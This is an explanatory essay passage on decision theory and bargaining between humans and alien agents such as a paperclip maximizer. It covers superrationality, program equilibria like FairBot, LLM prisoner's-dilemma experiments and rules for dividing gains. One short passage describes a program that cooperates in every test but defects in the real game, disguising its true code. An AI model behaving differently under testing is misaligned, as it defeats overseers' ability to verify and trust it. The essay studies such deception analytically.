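Hofstadter could not accept that conclusion. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose once, either to cooperate or to defect, and that choice would count against all nineteen others. In each pairing, both players would earn $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would get $57 in total if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

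Hofstadter argues for cooperating by comparing the choice to an arithmetic problem. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the United States who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If the dilemma also has one rational answer, every rational player in the same position will reach it. Then either all of them cooperate or all defect, and each player prefers that all cooperate. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way, expect the others to do so, and expect the others to have the same expectation of everyone else.

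He thinks the argument holds even when the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes. If a child corrects her answer from 49 to 39 at the last moment, she should also change what she expects to find in the other children's envelopes, even though her correction has no effect on what they wrote.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Axelrod, whose work had shown how well cooperation does in repeated games, defected without hesitation. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the question and defected because his choice could not affect anyone else's. Even the cooperators mostly disappointed Hofstadter. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to name him as a defector.

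This result is awkward for superrationality. Hofstadter can say that his friends reasoned badly, but then a player needs to know whether the others reason well, and clever people evidently do not always do so.

### How closely the choices must match

A weaker version of the argument needs only a probability. Let $p$ be the chance that the maximizer makes the same choice as the humans, whichever choice that is. The expected numbers of lives saved, in billions, are then

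$$\text{cooperate: } 2p + 0(1-p) = 2p$$

$$\text{defect: } 1p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p$$

Cooperating is better when $2p > 3 - 2p$, or $p > 0.75$. At 0.9, cooperating saves 1.8 billion people on average and defecting saves 1.2 billion. At 0.6, cooperating saves 1.2 billion and defecting saves 1.8 billion. The maximizer has the same threshold because its payoffs in paperclips are the same numbers.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. With Hofstadter's dollar amounts it is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Two of his friends picked at random would have made the same choice only about 56 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold even though they all knew him and had read the same letter.

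*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) associates this kind of reasoning with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what you should expect if you learn that you did it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. A causal decision theorist can accept that if humans cooperate, they will probably find that the maximizer cooperated too, but denies that this is a reason to cooperate. Similarly, people in hospital are sicker than other people, but staying away from hospital doesn't make anyone healthier. The calculation with $p$ gives the maximizer a $p$ chance of cooperating if humans cooperate and $1-p$ if they defect, as if the human choice could change what the maximizer does. The causal theorist uses the same probability $q$ in both cases, and again finds that defecting saves an extra billion lives.

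Defenders of cooperation answer that pairs who reason as they do save 2 billion people, while pairs of causal decision theorists save 1 billion. The causal decision theorist replies that those cooperators were lucky to meet other cooperators, and that each could have saved a billion more by defecting.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, offers another reason to cooperate. In this theory, a decision is the output of a calculation, and the best decision is the output that would lead to the best results wherever that calculation runs. If humans and the maximizer go through the same calculation, its result appears in both universes, just as 39 appears on both children's papers. Timeless decision theory was an earlier version. A commenter on *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a forum post about the column, traces its core to Hofstadter's remark that his letter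 called for reasoning rather than choice.

Under the functional theory, a correlation between two sides' choices is a reason to cooperate only if the choices come from the same calculation. Suppose radiation from the link between the dimensions makes both sides greedy on some days and generous on others. Their choices would match fairly often, but the radiation would cause the match, so it would give the functional theorist no reason to cooperate.

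The causal theorist's argument seems weakest for exact copies. If two copies of one program receive the same input and use no randomness, one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Two of the four cells in the table are therefore impossible, and it is odd to defend a choice by citing the 3 billion lives it would save in one of them. A causal theorist would still insist that the other copy's choice is a separate event, but few people would want to risk a billion lives on that distinction. The argument gets much stronger as the two players become less alike.

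### Would a paperclip maximizer choose as we do?

Two minds with different goals could still reason alike. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a mind could plan exactly as an ideal human would but value paperclips instead of lives. The payoffs are symmetric, so such a mind would have the same reasons to cooperate as the human. One early reader saw this argument but doubted that it applied to two minds with entirely different origins.

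The doubt is reasonable because the thesis also allows for a brilliant maximizer that follows causal decision theory and defects. Humans have never met this maximizer and have no record of its choices. They also disagree among themselves about the right answer, so it is unclear whose reasoning the maximizer is supposed to share.

Language models provide some evidence about how much capable artificial minds agree. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models from seven companies played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with identical instructions. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57. A repeated game gives players reasons to cooperate that Yudkowsky's story excludes, so these rates don't give a value for $p$, but they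 are evidence against the idea that any sufficiently capable reasoner arrives at the same answer.

Kundu and colleagues tested the one-shot game on nine models, telling each how similar the other player was on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. When they gave no similarity figure, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, having reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often giving the causal argument that it could not control the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, in seven trials out of ten, and never at the highest levels.

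Many of the models treated the score as a probability and calculated an expected value, much as above. But they usually assumed that a player who failed to match them would defect. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, defecting would then always save 1 billion people and cooperating would save $2p$ billion, which lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5. So how similar two players need to be depends on what dissimilar players do, which nobody knows in the paperclip story.

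The models were also easily persuaded that the other player was similar to them. Some cooperated when the researchers said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. A maximizer could easily exploit a player who cooperates on such weak evidence, and would gain a paperclip each time.

Kundu and colleagues cite one finding on the other side. In Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. If that held for capable minds in general, a maximizer would be more likely to cooperate. But these models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, unlike a paperclip maximizer from another dimension. Without other evidence, it is hard to see how humans could justify a $p$ above 0.75.

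### Programs that read each other

The two sides could cooperate without resembling each other if each could see how the other would choose. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses for the player who submitted it. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

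The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If humans and the maximizer both submit it, humans save 2 billion lives and the maximizer gets 2 paperclips. If humans submit anything else, the maximizer's CliqueBot defects and humans save at most 1 billion lives, so they have no reason to switch. Even a causal decision theorist can submit CliqueBot, since the code that humans submit affects what the other program does.

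However, Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs by even one irrelevant comment. Two civilisations in different dimensions would be very unlikely to write the same program down to the last character.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This may be surprising, because each is looking for a proof about what the other will do, and it seems that both searches could fail and both programs defect.

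The proof uses Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, in which one can also state facts about programs and proofs. Let $A$ mean that the humans' FairBot cooperates, and let $B$ mean that the maximizer's FairBot cooperates. We write $\Box A$ for "there is a proof of $A$".

1. By design, each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. So $\Box A \to B$ and $\Box B \to A$.
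2. A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof of each half. So $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$, and Peano Arithmetic can prove this.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that if Peano Arithmetic proves "if $X$ is provable, then $X$", it also proves $X$. Taking $X$ to be $A \land B$, it proves that both programs cooperate.

The proof therefore exists, each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate. The two bots can have different code and even use somewhat different systems of logic. The argument doesn't depend on what their owners want, so it works just as well between humans and pebble sorters.

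FairBot's default of defecting matters a great deal. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) compare DupocBot, a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to a fixed length, with its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots that can search long enough proofs prove that they will both defect, and do so, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier. Löb's theorem leads them to defection instead of cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open question by proving that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They checked their results in Lean, a proof-checking language.

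FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally. If the maximizer submitted such a program, FairBot would save 2 billion people when humans could have saved 3 billion. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

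Barasz and colleagues defend this apparent meanness with the example of a cold. A person with a cold could go out and spread it, and the virus could mutate and put the person in hospital. Formally, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the virus "cooperates" by staying mild, but nobody thinks the person is obliged to spread it in return. The comparison fits the story's paperclip maximizer better than the sorters because the maximizer, like the virus, feels nothing.

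### What the proofs assume

Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will therefore cooperate in a one-shot dilemma. Their proofs assume each side receives the other's true code and can search for proofs for as long as it needs. Critch showed that two FairBots still cooperate when they limit the length of the proofs they search, if the limit is high enough. According to Levine (2026) in *Math for AI safety*, how high it must be is still an open problem. Levine also describes programs that run the other program to see what it does, instead of using proofs. Two of these could simulate each other forever, so each sometimes acts without simulating, which lets the process end.

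The assumption about true code is harder to meet. Duclaux and colleagues suppose that each player can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. They prove that the pure equilibria (those without random choices) then lead only to outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. If humans could only test the maximizer's program from outside, it might cooperate in every test and then defect in the real game.

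Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which higher-earning kinds became more common. When the programs could read each other exactly, every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. When the programs knew less about each other, cooperation generally fell. These were small programs written for the purpose, and nobody can yet prove such things about a mind as complicated as a language model. But a complicated mind could submit a simple program to choose on its behalf, if the other side could be sure this program would make the choice.

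Language models can already read such programs fairly well without proving anything. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated game and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent with every name in the code scrambled. Stronger models have appeared since, but being wrong about one program in eight gives much less security than a proof, and the strategies in this test were not designed to mislead.

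Yudkowsky's story gives the two sides no chance to exchange programs. If they could, and the proofs succeeded, they would avoid bargaining only because the table has just one outcome worth agreeing on. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot only turn the problem into a bargaining problem. If the two sides could have divided substance S in any proportion, each could have proved that the other would keep a deal, but they would still have had to decide how many lives to trade for each paperclip.

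## Dividing the gains without a shared idea of fairness

In most deals with a strange agent, both sides would gain from any of many possible outcomes, some better for the humans and some better for the agent. They would have to pick one without a shared idea of what is fair.

### Rock and sunlight

Suppose humans and pebble sorters live in a planetary system with 100 units of rock and 100 units of sunlight. The sorters value a unit of rock at 1 and a unit of sunlight at 0.1, because it takes little power to move pebbles. Humans value rock at 0.1 and sunlight at 1. If each side takes half of everything, each gets a value of 50 × 1 + 50 × 0.1 = 55. If the sorters take all the rock and the humans take all the sunlight, each gets 100. The extra 45 for each side is its gain from trade, the amount it gains by agreeing compared with not agreeing.

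The disagreement point is what each side gets if they make no deal. Here it is (55, 55), with the sorters' utility first. It would be the same if they fought over everything with equal chances of winning and the fight destroyed nothing, since the winner would get 110 and the loser 0.

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The outcomes (100, 100) and (104, 60) are both on it, but the even split is not. In (104, 60), the sorters take 40 units of the sunlight as well as all the rock. Both sides prefer either deal to no deal, so the gains from trade give them a reason to agree but don't determine which deal they agree on.

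Two sides can gain from a compromise even if they dislike each other and disapprove of each other's goals. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines a struggle between people who want to preserve wild ecosystems and people who want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning total control, so if victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, each can expect 50. But they could agree to remove mostly the animals that the first group cares least about, such as insects that the larger animals don't need. If each side thinks this is 60 per cent as good as total victory, both get 60 for certain.

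Such deals work because the two sides care most about different things, or because each cares less about extra resources once it has plenty. If the sorters and a paperclip maximizer both want the same iron, and each values every unit equally, half the iron for certain is worth as much to each as an even chance of getting all of it. They gain from a deal only by avoiding the damage of a fight. Tomasik also describes an agent that prefers to fight. If its utility is the square of the matter it controls, an even chance of 100 units is worth 5,000 to it, while 50 units for certain are worth only 2,500. He thinks such agents are rare.

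### Why "we care more" has no meaning here

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the paper that founded the modern theory of bargaining, the mathematician John Nash sets each side's utility at the disagreement point to zero. This fixes the zero point of each side's scale, but either side can still multiply all its utilities by any positive number without changing its decisions.

If the sorters multiply all their utilities by 1,000, trading rock for sunlight gives them 100,000 units of utility and the humans 100, but this doesn't entitle the sorters to a larger share of the gains.

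In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 by his own numbers, and Jack gains 5 by his. We can't conclude from this that Bill got the better deal, because Jack could have written all his numbers ten times as large.

This seems wrong to most people when they think about two friends choosing a restaurant. If one hardly minds where they eat, they think the other should choose. Alex Appel, writing about bargaining theory in 2022, answers that the easygoing friend will probably trade the choice of restaurant for something else, and may also want the other to enjoy the meal, a wish that should be counted in the easygoing friend's own utility function. But a perfectly selfish diner with weak preferences would bargain just as hard as one with strong preferences. The paperclip maximizer would bargain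 just as hard too, however many lives were at stake.

Appel suggests avoiding the word "fair" here, because it brings in human ideas about need and desert. The replacement is a nonsense word, "chaa", for a mathematically special outcome that both sides could accept to avoid a destructive conflict and that is neutral enough for aliens to have probably thought of it too. To find it, one asks what each side could get without the deal, and not who needs the goods more. Appel thinks a chaa outcome must meet at least three conditions:

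- It lies on the Pareto frontier.
- It stays the same when either side shifts or stretches its utility scale.
- If the two sides are in mirror-image positions, they come out equal.

These conditions settle the case of rock and sunlight, because the two sides' positions are mirror images and (100, 100) is the only point on the frontier where they do equally well. Nash also shows that if both sides value money in proportion to its amount and can pay each other, they should end up with the same profit. But humans and sorters may have no such currency, and their positions will rarely be mirror images.

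### Two rules for 100 units of matter

Now suppose there are 100 units of matter and neither side can use any of it without a deal. The sorters' utility is the number of units they get, $x$, so the hundredth unit is worth as much to them as the first. The humans' utility is $\sqrt{100-x}$. Their first 25 units give them a utility of 5, and the other 75 would add only 5 more.

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome from all those two parties could agree on. Nash's rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which here is

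$$x\sqrt{100-x}$$

An even split gives a product of 50 × 7.07, or about 354. The product is highest, at about 385, when the sorters get 66.7 units and the humans get 33.3.

The best-known alternative comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal that the other side would not refuse. The sorters could get at most 100 and the humans at most 10, so the rule requires

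$$\frac{x}{100} = \frac{\sqrt{100-x}}{10}$$

The solution is $x = 61.8$, so the sorters get 61.8 units of matter and the humans get 38.2. Each side then has 61.8 per cent of the utility it would get from having all the matter.

Neither answer depends on the scales used to measure utility. If the humans multiply their utility by 1,000, every product in Nash's rule becomes 1,000 times as large, so the same division still gives the largest product. In the other rule, the 1,000 cancels out.

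Both rules give more matter to the sorters, who never have enough. At an even split, one more unit raises the sorters' utility by 2 per cent, while losing it lowers the humans' utility by only about 1 per cent, so moving it increases the product. The product keeps rising until the sorters have 66.7 units, where moving a unit makes the same percentage difference to both sides.

The humans are also less willing to risk a breakdown in the talks. They would be just as happy with 25 units for certain as with an even chance of all 100, whereas the sorters would want 50 for certain. In *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, Rausser and Simon (2016) recount a well-known result that, under both rules, a bargainer gets a better deal if they dislike risk less than their opponent does. They argue that the effect depends on which risks a bargainer dislikes, and that under Nash's rule the only dislike that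 matters is of gambles over outcomes worse than the expected deal.

For example, suppose humans instead valued every unit equally up to 50, and each further unit only a fifth as much. They would be as willing as the sorters to gamble over amounts up to 50, but less willing to risk those units for a chance at more than 50. Nash's rule would give each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would still favour the sorters, by 62.5 to 37.5, because it also depends on the humans' best possible outcome, which they would now value only slightly more than an even split.

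### Options that nobody takes

Both rules satisfy Appel's three conditions. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that each is the only rule of this standard kind that also satisfies a further axiom of its own. The choice between them depends on which axiom seems more reasonable.

Nash's extra axiom is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the two sides would choose a certain deal from a large set of options, they should also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. The proof that this leads to the largest product is short, and it works like this for the 100 units of matter:

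1. Stretch both scales so that the deal with the largest product becomes (1, 1). This means dividing the sorters' utility by 66.7 and the humans' by 5.77.
2. No possible deal now gives the two sides a total above 2. If one did, the two sides could mix it with (1, 1) by lottery and get a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the largest.
3. Draw a larger, symmetrical set around all the possible deals, with the line where the total is 2 as its edge. In this set the two sides are in mirror-image positions, so they must choose (1, 1).
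4. Take away the deals that were added. By the extra axiom, the two sides still choose (1, 1), which is 66.7 units for the sorters.

Many people find the axiom hard to accept. Suppose the sorters' ships turn out to carry at most 66.7 units. Nash's rule still gives the sorters 66.7, the most they can use, and the humans 33.3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule takes the sorters' loss into account and lowers their share to about 48. *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* repeats a similar objection from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A player whose best possible result is 100 gets 50 under Nash's rule, and still gets 50 if the best possible result falls to 50, though the player could reasonably expect more in the first case. Appel adds that options strongly favouring one side are useful as bargaining chips, since that side can offer to drop them if the other does the same.

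Nash defends the axiom by arguing that two rational parties who would settle on 66.7 with every option open should be willing to promise in advance not to consider anything higher. This is a fair point if they already know they will settle on 66.7. But the sorters might use the higher options to reach that settlement, and then they would be foolish to rule them out in advance. Economists are still revising the axiom. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) replaces it with modified versions that allow a rule to pick a wider set of outcomes.

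Kalai and Smorodinsky instead use monotonicity, which requires that if one side's options improve, so that it could get more at every level of utility for the other side, it should not end up with less. This plausible condition applies to utility, not matter. Suppose the humans had started out valuing every unit equally. Both rules would then have split the matter 50–50, giving the humans half of their best possible utility. When their utility becomes $\sqrt{100-x}$, measured as a fraction of the best, they are better off with any given share than before, but only because they have become easier to satisfy. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then raises them from 50 per cent of their best utility to 61.8 per cent while cutting their matter from 50 units to 38.2.

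Monotonicity also fails when a third party joins. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example with two possible deals. One party gets all it wants from either deal, a second gets all it wants from one and nothing from the other, and a third has the opposite preference to the second. If they toss a coin to choose between the deals, the first party still gets all it wants and the others can each expect half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires equal fractions, so the first party has to give up half of its gain, which benefits nobody. Goel and Krishnaswamy note that no rule for three or more parties can combine monotonicity with symmetry and Pareto efficiency. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which is about deals among many distant agents, also considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule less suitable than Nash's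 for such deals.

### A third answer

In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) rejects both rules. Suppose the humans and the sorters both want a moon that they cannot divide. Under both rules, an impartial arbitrator should toss a coin. But if the arbitrator maximises expected utility, the toss is worth the average of the two outcomes, which can't be higher than both. The arbitrator can therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing who gets the moon, but can't strictly prefer the toss.

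Peitler's own rule stretches each side's utility so that it runs from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at that side's best deal, and then maximises the sum. For the 100 units of matter, the sum is

$$\frac{x}{100} + \frac{\sqrt{100-x}}{10}$$

and it is highest when the sorters get 75 units.

| Rule | Matter for sorters | Matter for humans | Sorters' utility, % of best | Humans' utility, % of best |
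|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 57.7 |
| Peitler | 75 | 25 | 75 | 50 |

Peitler's argument is about arbitrators, and it is less convincing when there isn't one. The humans and the sorters each have their own utility function, and it is not obvious why the two together should behave like a single rational agent. Peitler argues that people who like the coin toss do so for other reasons, for example because it breaks ties or stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Two species that distrust each other might consider these very good reasons to toss a coin.

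Armstrong reached a similar sum by different reasoning in *Gains from trade*. He complains that a product of utilities has no natural meaning, and that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's emphasis on equality tends to lower what the parties can expect to get. He also worries about unequal power, because he doesn't think a republic that owns a galaxy would agree to spend a sizeable part of its production on a slug that owns one leaf. So he scales each side's utility so that 1 is what it would get by fully controlling the other's decisions. The slug would gain a vast amount from controlling the republic, and dividing by that amount makes each extra leaf for the slug count for almost nothing in the sum.

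A reader of the post found a serious problem. Suppose the sorters own 51 units of matter, the humans own 49, and both value every unit equally. Controlling the humans would gain the sorters 49 units, so each unit counts as 1/49 in the sorters' hands. By the same reasoning, it counts as only 1/51 in the humans' hands. The sum is therefore highest when the sorters get everything. If two of the sorters' units had belonged to the humans at the start, the humans would get everything instead.

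Armstrong accepts that a party can lose by his rule. He argues that a party that doesn't know whom it will meet should expect to gain more from the lucky deals than it loses in the unlucky ones. Another reader answered that most agents have a rough idea of how they compare with their likely partners. The humans with 49 units would certainly be better off staying at home. (Peitler's rule avoids this, because it considers only deals that leave nobody below the disagreement point.)

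The sorters can now cite Peitler and ask for 75 units, while the humans cite Kalai and Smorodinsky and offer 61.8. Neither side has lied or miscalculated. If there were exactly one chaa outcome, the two species could perhaps find it independently, just as both could find that 91 is 7 × 13. Appel doubts there is only one, because several rules seem about equally neutral.

### Accepting a bargain you think is unfair

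In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky proposes a way for two sides to deal with such a disagreement. He imagines a four-round prisoner's dilemma between players who can read each other's programs and so can reach binding agreements. In each round, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

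If both sides defect in all four rounds, each gets a total of 8. If both cooperate in every round, each gets 12, which the humans consider fair. But the sorters' program will cooperate in only three rounds, and the sorters want the humans to cooperate in all four, which would give the humans 9 and the sorters 14. The humans would get 9 by accepting and only 8 by refusing. Yudkowsky thinks they should refuse anyway, because if their program accepted 9, anyone who could read it would offer them nothing better.

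But if the sorters honestly had a different view of fairness, flatly refusing everything below 12 would hurt both sides. Suppose they think (11, 13) is fair. (This is approximate, because no mixture of these rounds gives quite that much.) Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain you consider fair. The humans can therefore accept (10, 11), because the sorters get 11 when they could have had 12 by agreeing with the humans, so they haven't gained from their different view. The sorters can also accept it, because the humans get 10 when they could have had 11. Each side thinks the other has been unreasonable, but both get more than 8.

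In practice, each side would prepare a list of outcomes that starts with the one it considers fair and gets gradually worse for both, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). They settle where the lists meet, or fall back on the disagreement point if their views are too far apart. Yudkowsky adds that each side must consider the other's alternatives. A paperclip maximizer that gets a poor price for half the paperclips it wanted is not penalized if it can buy the other half elsewhere on the same terms.

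Armstrong suggested in the comments that each side should get what the other side thinks it deserves. Of the 100 units of matter, the sorters would get the 61.8 that the humans think the sorters deserve. The humans would get the 25 that the sorters think the humans deserve, and 13.2 would go to waste. Neither side can enlarge its own share by changing its idea of fairness, because that idea affects only the other's share.

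One reader pointed out that this also removes any reason to be generous. The sorters would get 61.8 units whether they allowed the humans 25 or none, so a spiteful sorter could allow them none and lose nothing. The reader preferred Yudkowsky's lists, because a side that asks for too much always loses at least a little.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) works out how small this payment can be. It uses a prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. Each player thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. Under Armstrong's rule both would get 0.8. *Cooperative Oracles* adds a penalty, so that for every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it allows the other 0.1 less than 0.8. The best outcome $u$ that both can accept then satisfies

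$$u = 0.8 - 0.1\,(1.1 - u)$$

which gives each player about 0.77. The penalty costs each of them only 0.03, while their inflated claims have already cost them 0.2.

### Seven sweets to five

Sometimes the two sides can't waste a little of the surplus, and must accept an offer or walk away. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer proposes how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A causal decision theorist accepts any offer above zero, since a dollar is better than nothing. A proposer who knows this will offer one dollar out of ten.

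Yudkowsky's later rule is for the responder to refuse offers it considers unfair at random, often enough that the proposer expects slightly less from them than from a fair offer. The rule comes from a novel in which children divide twelve sweets, and *Probabilistic Negotiation* retells the example with ten dollars. Suppose the responder thinks 6 to 6 is fair and the proposer offers 7 to 5, keeping the 7. The responder accepts with a probability just under 6/7, so the proposer expects just under 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets. If the proposer tries to keep 8, the responder accepts with a probability a little further below 6/8, and the proposer expects slightly less again.

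The general formula for a proposer who asks for more than the responder thinks fair is

$$P(\text{accept}) < \frac{\text{proposer's fair share}}{\text{share the proposer asks for}}$$

The responder refuses just often enough to make greedy offers unprofitable. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, gives an example with ten dollars, in which the responder accepts an offer of \$4 83 per cent of the time. The proposer can then expect \$4.98, instead of \$5 from an equal split, and the responder can expect \$3.32. The proposer loses only two cents by making the unequal offer, but that is enough to remove the incentive to make it.

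Neither side can gain by distorting its idea of fairness if the other side sticks to 6 to 6. Suppose the responder, who would get 6 sweets with an honest claim, pretends to deserve 7. When the proposer offers 6, the responder has to keep up the pretence by accepting with a probability just under 5/6, and so gets fewer than 5 sweets on average. If the responder demands 7, a proposer who uses the same rule agrees with a probability just under 6/7, so the responder gets fewer than 6 on average. A responder who claims to deserve only 5 will get 5.

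This argument assumes that the proposer knows what kind of responder it faces. If some responders are more willing than others to accept low offers, a greedy offer may earn the proposer more on average. Yudkowsky describes responders who accept \$3 out of \$10 with 70 per cent probability, which gives the proposer an average of \$4.90. If more than one responder in fourteen instead accepts \$3 with 90 per cent probability, the average rises above \$5 and the proposer should offer everyone \$3. A responder who expects many of these softer players has to refuse more often to make up for them.

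People already do something like this, though not very precisely. In one experiment that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted \$5 in 96 per cent of cases, \$4 in 79 per cent and \$3 in 45 per cent. A proposer who offered \$3 could therefore expect only \$3.15. Under the rule, responders could have accepted \$3 up to about 71 per cent of the time without making the offer worthwhile, so they gave up a lot of money by rejecting it more often than necessary. People who scored well on a test of careful reasoning were too lenient with \$4 offers. They accepted 92 per cent of them, so a proposer could expect \$5.52 from offering \$4 and only \$4.95 from offering \$5.

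*Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand account of trying the rule at work, in a team that analyses financial risk. Before the annual reviews, the employee told the boss that the chance of staying would be 100 per cent after the highest rating, 90 per cent after an average one and 70 per cent after a poor one. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the employee stayed. The boss did not see the roll and had turned down an offer of a way to check it. Humans and sorters would presumably want a source of randomness that neither could rig. A commenter warned that in most workplaces negotiating this way would look like a nasty game and the employee would lose people's trust.

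### What the rule costs, and whose units it uses

When both sides are honest and still disagree, the rule destroys value that both wanted. A 7-to-5 offer fails about one time in seven, which wastes 1.7 of the twelve sweets on average. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the result is off the Pareto frontier. He was responding to Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always be on the frontier without giving anyone a reason to lie about their utility function.

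The loss is larger in the matter example. The sorters ask for 75 units and the humans think 61.8 is fair, so the humans accept with a probability just under 61.8/75, or about 82 per cent. The sorters can expect just under 61.8 units. The humans get 25 units if they accept and nothing otherwise, for an expected utility of 4.1. Under Armstrong's suggestion the sorters would also get 61.8 units, but the humans would be sure of their 25 units and a utility of 5. So if the two sides can leave 13 units unused, Armstrong's suggestion is better than risking the whole deal on a random refusal.

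One reader of the 2013 post objected that the approach assumes both sides measure utility in comparable units. Since each side can stretch and shift its scale, the two 12s in (12, 12) are not equal, and nothing makes that outcome fairer than (9, 14). Yudkowsky agreed that there is no standard way to split utilities evenly. He had assumed that each side has some method for picking a fair outcome, and was asking only what they should do when their methods disagree.

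The objection refutes the view that an outcome is fair because the two sides' utilities are equal. But Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both pick an outcome without comparing the two sides' units of utility, so either could serve as a side's idea of fairness. The formula for refusing an offer doesn't compare units either. The ratio 61.8/75 contains only the sorters' utilities, measured from the disagreement point, so if the sorters multiplied both numbers by 1,000, the humans would still accept 82 per cent of the time.

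The formula needs utilities, however, and amounts of matter can give the wrong answer. Suppose the humans ask for 50 units and the sorters, who follow Nash's rule, think 33.3 is fair. The humans' utilities are 7.07 for 50 units and 5.77 for 33.3, so the sorters should accept with a probability just under 82 per cent. If they divided 33.3 by 50 instead, they would accept only 67 per cent of the time, and both sides would lose more than necessary. To avoid this mistake, the sorters have to know how quickly extra matter loses value for the humans, and the humans may not want to tell them.

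## Making an agreement last: hidden goals, threats and merged goals

Every rule for dividing the gains from a deal depends on both sides' utilities, and each side can lie about its own. Even if both are honest, the deal may not last, because one side can later use threats to extort better terms or grow strong enough to ignore the old ones.

### The price of gravel

Suppose humans own a gravel bed that the pebble sorters want, and both sides accept iron bars as payment. The gravel is worth 0 or 4 bars to the humans, depending on whether they need it for concrete. It is worth 1 or 5 bars to the sorters, depending on how many heaps they could build from it. Each side knows its own figure and thinks the other's two figures are equally likely.

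A sale can benefit both sides unless the humans' figure is 4 and the sorters' is 1. In the other three cases it creates gains of 5, 1 and 1 bars, so the average over all four cases is 1.75. But a rule that brings about every worthwhile sale also has to make honesty pay:

1. Sorters who value the gravel at 5 can pretend to value it at 1. They will then get it half the time, whenever the humans' figure is 0, and pay about 1 bar at most. This earns them 4 bars half the time, or 2 on average, so the rule must give them at least 2 for telling the truth.
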